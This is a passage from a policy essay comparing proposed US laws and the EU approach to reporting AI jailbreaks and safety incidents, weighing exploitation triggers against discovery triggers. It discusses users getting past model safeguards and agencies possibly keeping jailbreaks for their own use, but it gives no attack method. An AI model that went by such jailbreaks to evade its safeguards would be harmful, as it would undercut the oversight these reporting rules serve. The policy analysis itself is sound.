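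Moran's bill also protects the companies that report. Plaintiffs and prosecutors couldn't use a report as evidence against the developer, though they could prove the same facts from independent sources. Governments couldn't use it to regulate the developer, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. The Commerce Department could share reports with intelligence agencies, and the bill doesn't stop those agencies from using a reported jailbreak in their own operations. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) adds that the department would develop the reporting thresholds in consultation with AI developers, who could contribute technical knowledge but also push to keep the duty narrow.

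The FRONTIER Act is clearer about incidents but does less about jailbreaks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four incident categories require no harm. None covers a user who gets past a model's safeguards. However, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months and list any serious weakness in how the developer controls catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore tell the government about an unexploited jailbreak without the developer's agreement, though perhaps months after its discovery.

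The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, avoids one of the doubts about the EU's law by expressly defining vulnerabilities to include attacks that get round a model's safety mechanisms. But reporting would be voluntary. Companies, civil society groups and academic researchers could send confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST, the federal standards agency, which would group reports of the same incident under one identifier. That would help with the many near-identical jailbreaks.

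Warner's bill also raises the question of whether jailbreaks belong in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which American agencies decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for their own use. Agencies would have to examine whether including jailbreaks would produce too many notices to vendors. That would be a concern only if the government might hold many jailbreaks, and the bill leaves open how many it could keep secret.

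Newer proposals give less detail on what would start a duty to report:

- Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a specified list.
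- On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released expert recommendations. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- A day later, three members of the House outlined the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises mandatory incident reporting without defining an incident.

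Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, while the SAFE AI Act would let states set stricter rules. If Anthropic's draft became law, California might be unable to adopt a stricter trigger than the federal one.

Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of these federal proposals had become law by late November. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page shows no movement since Moran's text went to a House committee in June, and its *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that bill in committee too. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

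The next Congress may be more receptive. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks, according to MeriTalk. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support compulsory incident reporting, though he calls the evidence less clear than for stronger export controls. He expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if they all voted together.

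### The case for keeping an exploitation trigger

The six cases are also a good argument for the EU's choice. An exploitation trigger clearly misses three of them because researchers found the jailbreak, but a government already knew about two of those three. UK AISI is a government institute, and Amazon telephoned American officials itself. The xAI report is the only one of the three where the authorities would probably have learned something entirely new from a duty on the developer, and they could have learned it through a channel for finders without any duty. A supporter of discovery triggers can reply that governments learned of the other two through luck and good connections, and nobody can list the serious jailbreaks that never reached an official.

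As with software, an exploitation trigger would also mean fewer reports and files that are less useful to a thief. Even if every account that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 had used a different jailbreak, which is very unlikely, the company would have filed only about 16 reports a week. Developers could test as much as they liked without having to file more reports.

Legal clarity is the weakest of the usual arguments for an exploitation trigger when the product is a chatbot. A discovery trigger with a severity threshold does need definitions of a universal jailbreak, a confirmed one, a fixed one and a duplicate, and companies could dispute each in court. The EU's test for exploitation already has official guidance, and any developer that sells an app in Europe has to know it. But that guidance doesn't help a developer judge a stranger's intentions from a conversation,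 and two honest companies could read the same conversation differently.

A law that kept the exploitation trigger could make it harder to avoid by requiring developers to preserve their logs as soon as they confirmed a serious jailbreak, search them within a few days and record the result. Developers would still report only malicious use, but an inspector could later check whether they had looked for it. This wouldn't help where a developer has no logs.
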